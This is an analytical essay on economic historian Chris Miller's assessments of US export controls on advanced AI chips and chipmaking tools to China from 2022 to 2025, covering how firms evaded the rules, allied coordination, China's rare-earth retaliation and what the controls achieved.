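# Chris Miller on US export controls on AI chips to China, 2022–2025

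## What did the October 2022 controls do, and what did Miller expect of them?

Chris Miller is an economic historian at the Fletcher School of Tufts University and the author of *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry published on 4 October 2022. Three days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Export controls forbid selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The October rules went much further than earlier US measures against Chinese technology firms, and journalists turned to Miller to explain them.

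Miller came to the subject through Russia, the topic of his earlier books. In *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?*, an interview with Klein (2022), he said he had wanted to know why the Soviet Union could build atomic weapons and put the first person into space but never mastered computing power.

### Chips, tools and AI

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, tiny switches whose on and off states represent the ones and zeros of digital computing. An advanced chip has billions of them. Training an AI model (building it from data) and inference (running the finished model to produce answers) both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. A graphics processor (GPU) can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor can do only a few, so GPUs became the standard AI chips, and developers link thousands of them together in data centres. A developer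 with less capable chips can still train a model, but needs more chips, more electricity or more time.

Very few companies can produce such a chip. Miller (2022) wrote in *What Silicon Valley must sacrifice to curb China's exploitation of U.S. tech* that Nvidia and AMD, both Californian, had a monopoly on the design of advanced GPUs. They send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Miller told Sacks in *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology* that TSMC makes 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors. TSMC buys its chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch, coat and inspect chips, mainly from American, Japanese and Dutch firms. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits, and each machine costs about $150 million. The industry names its generations of manufacturing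 technology, or process nodes, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips.

Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from serving a Chinese customer if the factory uses American machines. The foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department restrict what foreign factories make with them. Miller told the political science site Good Authority in October 2022 that every advanced chipmaker needs some of these machines, so the restriction works worldwide as long as American firms keep their monopoly on them. China was vulnerable to such restrictions, having spent more on imported chips than on imported oil for a decade.

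### The rules of 7 October

Miller gave his fullest account of the rules that month in *What the US Just Did to China's Semiconductor Industry*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (Weisenthal and Alloway, 2022). He explained that two kinds of restriction had applied until September. China could not obtain the very best tools, above all EUV machines, and certain named companies, most prominently Huawei, could not buy some American technology or, in some cases, use TSMC's factories.

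The new rules extended the ban on chipmaking tools from leading-edge equipment to equipment up to three generations behind it. Anyone shipping American tools to a Chinese plant that made logic chips, the kind that process data, at 16 nanometres or below now needed a licence. Separate restrictions covered GPUs for AI and data centres, and chips bound for Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia and AMD had already learned of limits on their best AI chips by 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

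The last part of the controls barred American citizens, green card holders and companies from working with a range of advanced Chinese chip firms. Miller thought this had surprised the industry most, because many dual citizens worked in Chinese chipmaking, some as chief executives of its biggest firms. They would have to choose between their jobs and their American citizenship.

The rules also cut off components to Chinese companies trying to build their own tools. For most of these transactions, the Commerce Department announced a "presumption of denial", meaning that a firm could apply for a licence but should expect a refusal. Foreign manufacturers with plants in China, such as TSMC and the large South Korean firms, could be exempted. Some commentators hoped that officials would soften the other restrictions in the same way. Miller advised against counting on it, since the administration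 had spent two years on the rules and seemed to be getting the results it wanted.

The controls left older technology mostly open. Chinese factories could still buy equipment for making chips above the 16-nanometre line, which go into cars, appliances and industrial machinery. Miller called the package targeted for that reason, and sweeping because its message at the top end was "no more progress towards advanced nodes". The new rules changed the aim of US policy as well as its scope, because they set a fixed limit. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* cites Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who described the earlier approach as a "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead while China also advanced.

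Miller expected the controls to achieve less than they were meant to. In December 2022 he told Kuo (2022), in *Chip War*, that he expected them to be "partially effective" at keeping advanced GPUs out of China and "fairly effective" at slowing its progress in leading-edge chipmaking. He thought the controls would hurt China more over time, as the chips it could get fell further behind those available elsewhere. He had written in his October article that Chinese firms would need at least a decade to develop advanced chipmaking at home, if they ever managed it. He also told Good Authority that even if China became able to make everything it imported in 2022, it might still be behind in 2032, because it had to "catch a train that is racing forward".

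The ten-year forecast is hard to check because Miller did not define "advanced". A factory making 7-nanometre chips is well past the threshold BIS set in 2022 but still years behind TSMC. China could pass that threshold early and still trail the most advanced manufacturers for decades, while making chips good enough for a great deal of AI work.

By the time Miller spoke to Kuo, there was already reason to expect less of the limits on GPUs. On 7 November, a month after the rules came out, Nvidia had announced the A800, a version of its A100 slowed just enough to sell legally in China. David Goldman, a commentator on Chinese technology, thought this showed that officials had written the rules clumsily. In *Chipperdämmerung*, Goldman (2023) reported from industry sources that a competent lawyer could find a way around most of them. That claim proved too strong for the limits on tools and people,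 which Nvidia's redesign did not loosen. But Goldman had a point about AI chips, and BIS rewrote that part of the rules a year after issuing them.

### Why Washington acted

The economics writer Noah Smith had expected the United States to hold controls like these in reserve to deter China from moving against Taiwan. In an email interview for his newsletter, Noahpinion, titled *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, he asked Miller why it had not. The interview dates from mid-2023, since Smith asked about China's recent ban on many sales by Micron, an American memory chip maker, which Beijing had announced that May.

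Miller said American officials were worried about China's intentions toward Taiwan over the coming decade and had few ways to affect its military and intelligence capabilities within five to ten years. One plausible way was to slow its chip industry and computing capacity, at a time when armed forces were starting to experiment with AI. He had told Bluhm (2022), in *Electronic arms race*, that the military balance had moved sharply in Beijing's favour over two decades and that China would probably go on building more ships and aircraft than the United States. He told Kuo that the American strategy was to stay ahead in computing and "hope" that the lead would produce more capable weapons.

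He also pointed to YMTC, a Chinese memory maker with heavy state backing that was advancing quickly with tools imported from the United States and its allies. Apple had been preparing to put YMTC's chips into iPhones until the October rules interrupted the plan. Miller argued that nobody could plausibly claim China would stop advancing if Washington left things as they were.

Miller's remaining reason was that threats had a poor record. The prospect of sanctions had not stopped Russia from invading Ukraine, so he saw no compelling case for saving chip controls as a deterrent against China. This is his weakest reason, because one failed threat is little evidence about threats in general, and a threat loses its force once a government carries it out. Washington could still threaten to restrict the trade in older chips and tools, though.

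Miller's October article explained why the rules covered all of China instead of only its arms makers. The United States had spent years trying to block Chinese firms with military links while letting chips flow to commercial ones, but researchers working from public records kept finding American chips in Chinese military projects. Unlike a missile, a GPU can be used for weather forecasting one day and weapons research the next, and once it is in China the American government cannot control who uses it. Miller wrote that a countrywide ban was the only effective way to keep American technology out of the Chinese military. On Odd Lots, he traced the thinking behind the controls to the late Obama years and credited the security bureaucracy more than any president.

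### How much would it matter to an army?

The military case has an obvious weakness, which Smith put to Miller: weapons mostly run on old chips, and China can make old chips.

Miller replied with a comparison to cars. A new car might contain a thousand chips, most of them very simple, like the one that moves a window up and down. Features people pay extra for, such as radar sensors and partly autonomous driving, need much better chips. Some of the most sophisticated are outside the car, in mobile phone masts and in the data centres where manufacturers train their driving software.

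Military equipment follows the same pattern, in his account. Most chips in a tank or missile are low-end, while those that give one side an advantage are in the sensors, communication networks and data centres that guide and train the weapons. The HIMARS rockets that Ukraine fired at Russian forces do not themselves need very advanced chips, but they depend on targeting information from many sensors and from processors that can pick a signal out of noise or tell a tank from a truck. Satellite guidance is now cheap enough for any smartphone, but a missile that has to dodge countermeasures while an enemy jams its satellite signal needs better guidance.

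Miller told Smith that no single missing chip would halt China's military modernisation, because engineers can always design around a missing part. Each time they do, they give up some performance, power efficiency or reliability. Miller claimed only that the controls would make those trade-offs worse.

Goldman thought technology controls had no bearing on whether America could defend Taiwan in the foreseeable future. His review credited China with 2,000 advanced shore-based missiles, 1,000 modern combat aircraft, 60 submarines and a layered satellite network, all running on chips it could make at home. He thought these already gave China a decisive advantage out to 1,000 kilometres or more from its coast. He argued that an American defence against the missiles would need advances in fields such as lasers and space-based interceptors, which faster computing alone could not supply. He compared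 chips to nineteenth-century railways, whose reach mattered more to an army than whether the trains ran at 40 or 70 miles an hour.

Miller and Goldman disagree mainly about timing. Miller accepts that most of the electronics in a missile is simple. Goldman's inventory covers forces that existed in early 2023, so it cannot show whether AI-guided drones or automated targeting will decide a battle in 2032, the period Miller had in mind. But Miller offered a mechanism and some illustrations rather than measurements, and he admitted that outsiders know less about military drone programmes than about self-driving cars. His car comparison also doesn't refute Goldman's wider complaint that what a country does with its chips matters more than how fast they are. Goldman thought China was ahead in using them in automated ports, mines and factories.

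The Cold War, Miller's own field, poses a harder problem for the military argument. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who studies the semiconductor industry, noticed that *Chip War* plays down the effect of Western export controls on the Soviet Union, then treats controls on China as a potentially devastating weapon. Flamm (2024) wrote that the reader "is left wondering what changed". His own figures suggest that a government trying to block supply now has far fewer firms to police. There were already 17 American producers of integrated circuits in 1965, but by 2024 only three firms in the world could manufacture at the leading edge.

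Flamm also cites declassified CIA reports that the Soviet Union obtained enough foreign chipmaking equipment and materials for its military needs, at very high cost, while civilian industry bore most of the shortage. If Beijing also gives its armed forces priority for scarce chips, controls that Washington justified on military grounds will hurt Chinese internet companies and AI laboratories most. Miller's point that no one can police the line between civilian and military use explains why the ban had to be general, but it gives no reason to think that the military would run short of chips.

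### Would the controls push China to build its own?

The most common objection to the controls is that they are self-defeating. Critics argue that China would have kept buying American chips without the controls, but will now learn to make its own, and American firms will lose both a market and a technological lead.

Miller answered that this "gets the chronology backward". Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, had called for an end to dependence on American technology since at least 2014, eight years before the controls, and had spent billions of dollars a year pursuing it. Even if that policy had been failing, Miller had seen no one explain how the controls would make Beijing better at it. Funding was already vast and did not seem to have risen. Chinese officials had learned nothing from the controls, since they had sought self-sufficiency because they already knew how dependent they were.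 Miller allowed that the controls might have changed relations between Chinese firms and their government in a way that led to smarter policy, but he had not seen anyone explain how and remained sceptical.

This convincingly answers the claim that Washington gave China the idea of self-sufficiency, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that Washington strengthened China's pursuit of it. Miller had partly accepted that second claim in December 2022, when he told Kuo that China would probably respond with "more indigenization" of its chipmaking. A government can want self-sufficiency for years while companies prefer to buy foreign chips. Before October 2022, Chinese internet firms had good commercial reasons to buy from Nvidia, whose chips were better and whose programming software, CUDA, their engineers already knew. Chinese factories had similar reasons to buy American tools. The state was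 funding Chinese suppliers, but the best customers were buying abroad. Miller noted in the same interview that electronics was the only major part of China's economy still free of serious pressure to "buy Chinese".

The controls changed those customers' incentives, because a firm that cannot get the best foreign product, or fears losing it next year, has its own reason to order from a domestic supplier and help it improve. Miller had explained on Odd Lots that such orders matter because toolmakers get better by working closely with the factories that use their machines, as ASML and its rivals do with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. That explanation from a few months earlier, combined with the loss of foreign supply, covers most of the mechanism that he said nobody had described.

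He had drawn the opposite lesson from it. He expected Chinese toolmakers to improve slowly, because they would be learning from factories with smaller volumes and older processes, in a closed system where everything is second or third best. He may well be right, since a stronger incentive to build these machines does not supply the skill, and they are among the most complex ever made. China was also advancing when the market was open, as YMTC did with imported tools. The controls slowed China on balance only if it advances more slowly with domestic tools than it would have with imported ones, and we can't tell that from the fact that Beijing set its goal in 2014.

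### The "sweet spot"

When Smith asked whether Washington should follow up with more controls, Miller thought officials would have to update the existing ones regularly, since China would set up shell companies to evade them. But he was cautious about major new expansions, "at least for now". To him, the controls already seemed likely to delay China at the cutting edge, and extending them to older technology would achieve less because Chinese firms were better able to replace American tools there with their own.

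His third argument was that tighter rules could end China's spending on American chips. American policy was in what he called the export control sweet spot, where the rules were probably holding back China's technology but China still believed its best course was to spend many billions of dollars a year on these chips. That spending paid for research at American companies and kept the money from their Chinese competitors.

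The early figures fitted this picture. In the week the interview appeared, Smith reported in *At least five interesting things for the middle of your week (#6)* (Noahpinion) that China's imports of chipmaking equipment had been falling since October 2022, while its total output of chips, most of them older types, had met only "a bump in the road". The fall in imports shows that the rules were reducing trade, but it is too early a measure to show whether Chinese engineers had lost ground.

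Miller recognized that hitting the sweet spot depended partly on what Beijing believed, which the United States could not control. He told Smith that, in the short run, foreign firms' share of China's chip market was more pressing to watch than the progress of Chinese factories. Foreign firms still dominated that market in 2023. But Beijing had just shut Micron out of part of it, and Miller wondered whether China's leaders were now committed enough to self-sufficiency to make Chinese companies buy domestic chips even when they were worse.

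## Could the controls survive evasion, gaps between allies and retaliation?

The sweet spot could last only if restricted chips and tools stayed out of China, and Miller never expected the first version of the rules to keep them out. "Export controls are inevitably a game of whac-a-mole," he told Noahpinion in 2023. By then Nvidia had spent months selling China chips that legally avoided the restrictions.

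### Chips designed to fit the limits

Under the October 2022 rules, an AI chip needed a licence only if it both had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Officials cared about the speed of data exchange because chips that train a large model together have to keep passing results to each other.

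Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and it reached the limits on both score and connection speed. The A800 had the same score but needed no licence because Nvidia slowed its connection to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then slowed the connection on its newer H100 and sold that chip as the H800, with a connection of 300 gigabytes a second, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

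CSIS thinks officials underestimated how far buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and wrongly relied on a connection speed that manufacturers could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, discussed the consequences with Miller in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the start of 2025. Heim said the redesigned chips were just as effective as the restricted ones and that the United States had lost a year because of the oversight. Chinese developers could also keep using the chips they had bought in that time.

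BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion in October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked through the new rules for more than 100 chips. Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of connection speed, including the A800 and H800. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, BIS also wanted to restrict scores as low as 1,600, but that threshold alone would have covered discontinued chips and ordinary gaming chips. So it added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scores 1,600 on 270 square millimetres has a density of 5.93, just over the limit of 5.92, and needs a full licence for China. If the designer spreads the same performance over 400 square millimetres, the density falls to 4 and the exporter can apply for an expedited licence instead.

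Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get around the new limit and enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia still designed another chip for China, the H20, and sold it for well over a year.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to memory, banning sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of grade HBM2E and above. AI chips use HBM, stacks of memory mounted beside the processor, because a GPU can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. CSIS gives HBM's speed as 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times that of traditional memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron held the entire HBM market in 2023. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors depended on Samsung's supply of it.

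The same update tightened the limits on tools. Companies had been able to sell American-designed tools to advanced Chinese factories if they made the tools abroad and no American took part. BIS ended this by extending the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. It also addressed a workaround at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC had connected an advanced factory to an older one with a bridge, and an automated track carried silicon wafers across it. The two worked as a single plant but counted as separate under the rules.

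Heim told Miller that the HBM limits probably hamper running AI models more than training them, because running them takes more memory. Miller wondered whether this changed the argument for the controls. He suggested that officials concerned about training can name an application they want to prevent, whereas limiting the capacity to run a model with a million different uses is "more about productivity and less about discrete national security use cases". Heim replied that it depends, and that the reasoning behind the controls had changed, since discussions in 2022 hardly mentioned the most advanced AI models but officials had begun to address them by 2023. Miller's question is still awkward for the case he had made in 2022, which rested on keeping American chips out of Chinese weapons programmes, because a limit on running models falls mostly on ordinary businesses.

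### Two inspectors and two million chips

Miller and Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, described tough rules with "leaky enforcement" in *How to Stop Our High-Tech Equipment from Arming Russia and China*, which The New York Times published on 29 December 2023. A 2004 agreement allowed only two American export control officers to work in China, where they made about 55 site visits a year and checked roughly 1 per cent of licences. Companies often had more than 100 days between the request for a visit and the visit.

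Toolmakers said they could not control what happened to their machines after selling them. Miller and Schneider suspected that some preferred not to know. They wanted the government to make manufacturers fit tamperproof location devices to restricted tools. Investigators could then see where a machine had been, and ideally the machine would shut down if it was moved to a banned factory. They pointed out that banks had built impressive compliance departments once the US Treasury started fining them billions of dollars.

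In the biggest known leak, the machines never left Taiwan, so trackers inside them would not have caught it. TSMC could not make AI chips for Huawei, so Huawei worked with a shell company that ordered them. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Miller wrote that this company illegally obtained over two million chips from TSMC before the scheme ended in 2024. That is more than ten times the 200,000 AI chips that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, expected Huawei to produce in 2025. Miller concluded that Huawei's largest supplier was the shell company, not any Chinese factory.

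Contract chipmakers are easy to deceive in this way. CSET explained that they have no technology for checking a customer's design file against the performance limits, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. Under the October 2023 update, they were supposed to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. CSET thought this would make evasion significantly harder, but the shell company kept buying until 2024.

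In 2023 Miller had predicted the use of shell companies, but not on anything like this scale. TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave in July 2025, reports that the number of smuggled chips surprised him, because people had expected thousands at most. According to the summary, he also argued that broad rules without serious enforcement are worse than no rules. That claim goes further than his own evidence. In the AI Frontiers article, published the same week, he found that enforcement had been "much less effective" than most observers expected, but he still credited the limits on tools with leaving China a marginal producer of AI chips. He also doubted that anyone could keep smuggling millions of chips, given the logistics.

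### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in foreign data centres. The 2023 update stopped companies headquartered in China from buying restricted chips for their subsidiaries abroad, and extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries. But CSET pointed out that these companies could still rent the chips from cloud providers outside China, including American ones.

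In *The global chip war could turn into a cloud war*, a 2024 Financial Times article about this trade, Miller compared AI data centres to the supercomputers that the United States sold to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Washington allowed those sales for weather forecasting but not for nuclear simulations, and required the Soviets to accept permanent foreign monitors and hand over data for American intelligence to analyse. Miller thought governments would compete over who builds and controls AI data centres. According to a summary by Durden (2024), one of his examples was a data centre in Kenya that Microsoft planned with G42, an Emirati company whose ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms worried Washington.

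By July 2025 Miller thought the controls might be "surprisingly leaky" here too. According to the TBPN summary, he expected tighter rules on large purchases of computing power within two years, because American cloud companies checked their customers far less carefully than banks did.

Sixteen months later, on 19 November 2026, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access in other countries to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. About 2,400 A100s, or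 far fewer newer chips, would reach that. Operators must count linked data centres together, so they cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between sites. Those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on.

Miller was right about the direction and the timing, although he had discussed checks by American cloud companies and BIS targeted overseas data centres. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works. It depends on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers, and the TSMC case shows how little a supplier may know.

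In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group estimates that American computing capacity in 2027 will be about six times what Chinese companies can use. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, would raise that to twelve times. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of closing loopholes from the effect of ending legal sales.

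### Why the United States needed the Dutch and the Japanese

American companies design most AI chips, but they share the market for chipmaking tools with ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. If the United States alone restricts a type of machine that a foreign competitor also makes, a Chinese factory can buy the competitor's version. The American company then loses the sale, and the restriction fails to keep such machines out of China.

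Miller initially said, on Odd Lots in October 2022, that Dutch and Japanese sales to China would fall along with American ones, because there is "no point in buying half a production line". This only helps the controls while China cannot get substitutes for the American machines, and a Japanese company that learned to make one would have a customer in China. By 2023, Miller was telling Noahpinion that the United States, acting alone, could not keep China from catching up.

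The most important restriction was the Dutch one that kept ASML's EUV machines from SMIC, which Washington began pressing for in 2018. Without it, SMIC would have received its first machine in 2019. Miller argued in AI Frontiers that SMIC would probably have bought many more and become a larger producer of advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC. That is a guess, and it assumes SMIC could have learned to run the machines well, although Intel and Samsung have them and still trail TSMC.

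Smith asked whether China could get ASML's advanced machines through a third country. Miller put the chance at "close to zero". ASML makes only a few dozen a year, for a handful of customers, and each takes several aeroplanes to move. The machines also need ASML staff on site at all times, so a stolen one would soon stop working.

Miller thought copying an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine would be easier than smuggling one, but still monumentally hard. ASML needed three decades to develop the machine, even with its customers' help. A copy would need the smoothest mirrors ever made, but Miller thought making the machine reliable would be harder than making any single part. An EUV machine has hundreds of thousands of components. If it had only 100,000, and each failed once a year, something would break about every five minutes. For the machine to run for a week between failures,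 the average component would have to last some 1,900 years. China was also behind in the machines that deposit, etch and measure the layers of a chip. If China managed to build the whole set within five years, Miller said, ASML would by then be selling something better.

His argument about EUV is convincing, but SMIC managed without EUV machines for a while. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made on older lithography machines. SMIC printed each layer in several simpler exposures, as TSMC had done for its own early 7-nanometre chips. Chinese toolmakers have also improved faster than many expected. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a February 2026 analysis that found Chinese chipmaking equipment more mature than would have seemed plausible a few years earlier. This counts against Miller's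 expectation that Chinese toolmakers would improve slowly. It is weaker evidence about EUV, because the article's example is a Huawei project to make 7-nanometre chips, which do not need EUV.

The older machines made allied cooperation more urgent. In March 2023 the Netherlands agreed to restrict the most advanced of them, along with tools useful for printing in several exposures, and Japan adopted similar controls. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security wrote that the October 2023 update showed much better alignment with allies than a year before. Her comments appeared in *In Brief* (2023), a panel by Bauerle Danzman, Ezell and colleagues that included Miller. By then BIS had authorised certain shipments for South Korean chipmakers. Miller had explained on Odd Lots that Washington never meant to disrupt the plants that Korean and Taiwanese companies run in China. The exemptions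 also meant those governments did not have to choose between their own industries and American policy.

Unlike the United States, Japan and the Netherlands never barred their citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories, as War on the Rocks noted. Miller considered coordination with allies essential, but it was still incomplete in December 2025, three years after the first rules. In a Washington Post article that month, *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* (2025), he cited a House committee report on how Japanese and European controls on tools remained weaker than American ones, which gave China advanced technology while hurting American toolmakers. He thought correcting this would suit President Trump's "America First" agenda.

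### China hits back

In 2022 Miller thought China had no good way to retaliate. The obvious response, refusing American chips, would have deprived Chinese electronics factories of parts they could not get at home.

China's first moves were mild enough to fit that view. When Beijing shut Micron out of part of its market in May 2023, it chose a company whose memory chips Chinese buyers could replace with Samsung's or SK Hynix's. Micron kept expanding a factory in China. Miller told Noahpinion that the ban should surprise nobody because Chinese leaders had long wanted to buy fewer foreign goods, though most people took it as revenge for the chip controls. In October 2023, days after BIS updated its rules, China announced export controls on graphite. By the end of 2024 it had restricted other critical minerals and opened an investigation into an old Nvidia acquisition, which CSIS read as a shift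 from restraint to active countermeasures.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, gave China much more leverage because it dominates their refining. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them, and Chatham House's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy* (2025) reported that exporters had stopped shipments while they waited for approval. The United States responded by freezing sales of jet engines, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Rare Earths Are the Key to Winning the China-US Trade War* (2025). In June Trump announced that exports would resume.

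Beijing went further in October. Semafor's *The US is paying the price for complacency with China* described a licensing system under which manufacturers anywhere would need China's approval to export products containing even a trace of Chinese rare earths. In *China has copied America's grab*, published in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell saw this as China copying the foreign direct product rule, which the United States had used to claim authority over chips that other countries made with American tools.

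Miller wrote about this in a 2025 Financial Times article, *China's weaponisation of rare earths is a new kind of trade war*. In 2022 he had seen no good option for China, but now he was writing about one that worked. In his defence, China imposed the April restrictions in response to Trump's tariffs, not the chip controls, and for more than two years it had done little that hurt. But he had been asking what China could do, and its hold on rare earths was already well known in 2022. He seems to have looked for retaliation within the chip trade, where China was weak, and paid too little attention to what it could withhold elsewhere.

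China may not keep this leverage for long. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that every restriction pushes other countries to adjust faster, and pointed to a large American deal with Australia on mineral processing and nearly $1 billion in US government funding for supply chains. Miller had rejected critics' version of the same argument about American chip controls, arguing that wanting to replace a supplier is different from being able to. Refining metals may be easier than building an EUV machine, but Beijing can slow other countries' efforts to replace Chinese supply. EUISS (2026), the European Union's security research institute, found that China had kept export volumes low since imposing its restrictions, which left foreign companies unable to build up stocks or expand production outside China.

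The threat of Chinese retaliation has already affected American chip policy. Rhodium expects Washington to follow a muddled path between selling computing power to China and cutting it off, partly because officials fear how Beijing would respond to strict enforcement.

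## By 2025, had the controls worked?

In December 2022, Miller expected the controls to limit China's chipmaking more than its supply of AI chips. His July 2025 AI Frontiers article, which also described Huawei's shell company, assessed China's ability to make advanced chips, the quality of its AI models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure (the chips and servers inside data centres). He concluded that the controls had severely held back chipmaking and kept Chinese hardware out of other countries' data centres, but had not seriously slowed the development of China's AI models.

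How much the finding about models counts against the controls depends on the controls' purpose. Miller's case in 2022 was mostly about weapons. In 2025 he wrote that officials had also been following scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve when trained with more computing power, and had wanted to constrain China's AI industry. Chris McGuire, who handled technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, gives the same account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast with the writer Sebastian Mallaby. McGuire recalls that some colleagues were certain the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility. If Miller and McGuire are right about the purpose, Chinese models are a fair test of the policy.

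### What SMIC might have become

To judge the effect on chipmaking, Miller imagined what would have happened if China could have bought the tools it wanted. Once SMIC had EUV machines, Beijing would have put more public money into the company, and it would have become second only to TSMC. Western manufacturers would have expected SMIC to drive down profits, so they would have invested less in their own factories. On this account, blocking the sale of EUV machines slowed chipmaking in China and protected it elsewhere.

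Miller's evidence for the last step is the market for older-generation chips. China has had free access to the tools for making them, and he wrote that its expansion has discouraged Western investment in the same way. This makes it plausible that Beijing would have subsidised SMIC and that competitors would have retreated. It is weaker evidence that SMIC could have mastered EUV, because manufacturers already understand the older processes well.

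The answer also depends on which controls we imagine removing. Without any of them, Huawei could have kept ordering its processors from TSMC, as it did until 2020, and Chinese internet companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips. SMIC would have had better tools but fewer customers. It would have done best if Washington had allowed China to buy the tools but not the chips, and Miller does not say whether he has that scenario in mind.

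Miller thought better tools would also have helped China make high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, China's leading company in that field, faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC but could not buy EUV machines or certain other advanced tools. Huawei still got most of this memory from abroad.

CXMT did much better in memory overall. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that China's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing to 5 per cent in five years, and treats this as evidence that Chinese companies can advance despite restrictions. The same growth could equally support Miller's view, since CXMT had access to more chipmaking tools than SMIC did.

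### Counting the chips

Miller's evidence that China made few AI chips included the two million that came from TSMC and Lutnick's forecast that Huawei would make 200,000 in 2025. He added that in 2024 China had legally imported around one million chips that Nvidia had downgraded for the Chinese market.

These figures count different things. Lutnick's is a forecast of Huawei's output in 2025, and the Nvidia figure is a reported total of finished chips bought in 2024. The TSMC figure covers the whole life of the scheme, and CSIS describes the items as chiplets, pieces of silicon that Huawei still had to package. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's newer AI processor, needs two of them. Two million would therefore make about one million processors, roughly five times Huawei's expected output for 2025 rather than ten. The totals may overlap, because Miller does not say whether the 200,000 includes processors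 that Huawei assembled from TSMC's silicon. Chip counts also don't measure how much work each chip can do.

Comparing total computing power, which depends on both the number of chips and the performance of each, avoids most of these problems. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. McGuire's estimate for 2026 is also about 4 per cent, on the most generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. These estimates support Miller's conclusion better than his own figures did. Somala and Bye also think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because the controls restrict its most important ways of expanding.

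SMIC's technology has kept improving, though. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* reported that SMIC had made the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone with a new process, N+3, which shrinks its 7-nanometre technology further without EUV machines. TechInsights found that N+3 still fell well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

Adam Ereli, a former American ambassador, drew a different conclusion from the same teardown. In RealClearMarkets in February 2026, he called the October 2022 controls futile and said SMIC had developed a 5-nanometre chip to rival Samsung's. That overstates what TechInsights found. Another teardown, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, was more favourable to SMIC. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis found that N+3 matches the transistor density of some processes that use EUV, although it cannot compete with the newest ones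 from Intel and TSMC.

SMIC's ability to make a good phone processor is also a poor guide to how many AI chips it can make. One defect can ruin a chip, and larger chips are more likely to have one. McGuire therefore expects much higher failure rates for AI chips, which are larger, than for phone chips. SMIC has found ways to make advanced chips without EUV, but they are expensive and waste a lot of silicon. A 2026 Asia Society article defending the controls cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips.

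### Did fewer chips mean worse models?

Miller asked whether China's hardware problems had held back its models and answered "not really". Models from Alibaba and DeepSeek scored highly on benchmarks that developers commonly use to compare AI systems. He cited Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which showed that Chinese laboratories were fast followers at worst. By all accounts, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had also done very well with the models it uses to recommend videos.

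Chinese AI companies complained about the controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips." McGuire takes complaints like this as proof that Chinese AI would be better with more chips. He is probably right, and Miller's finding does not rule this out.

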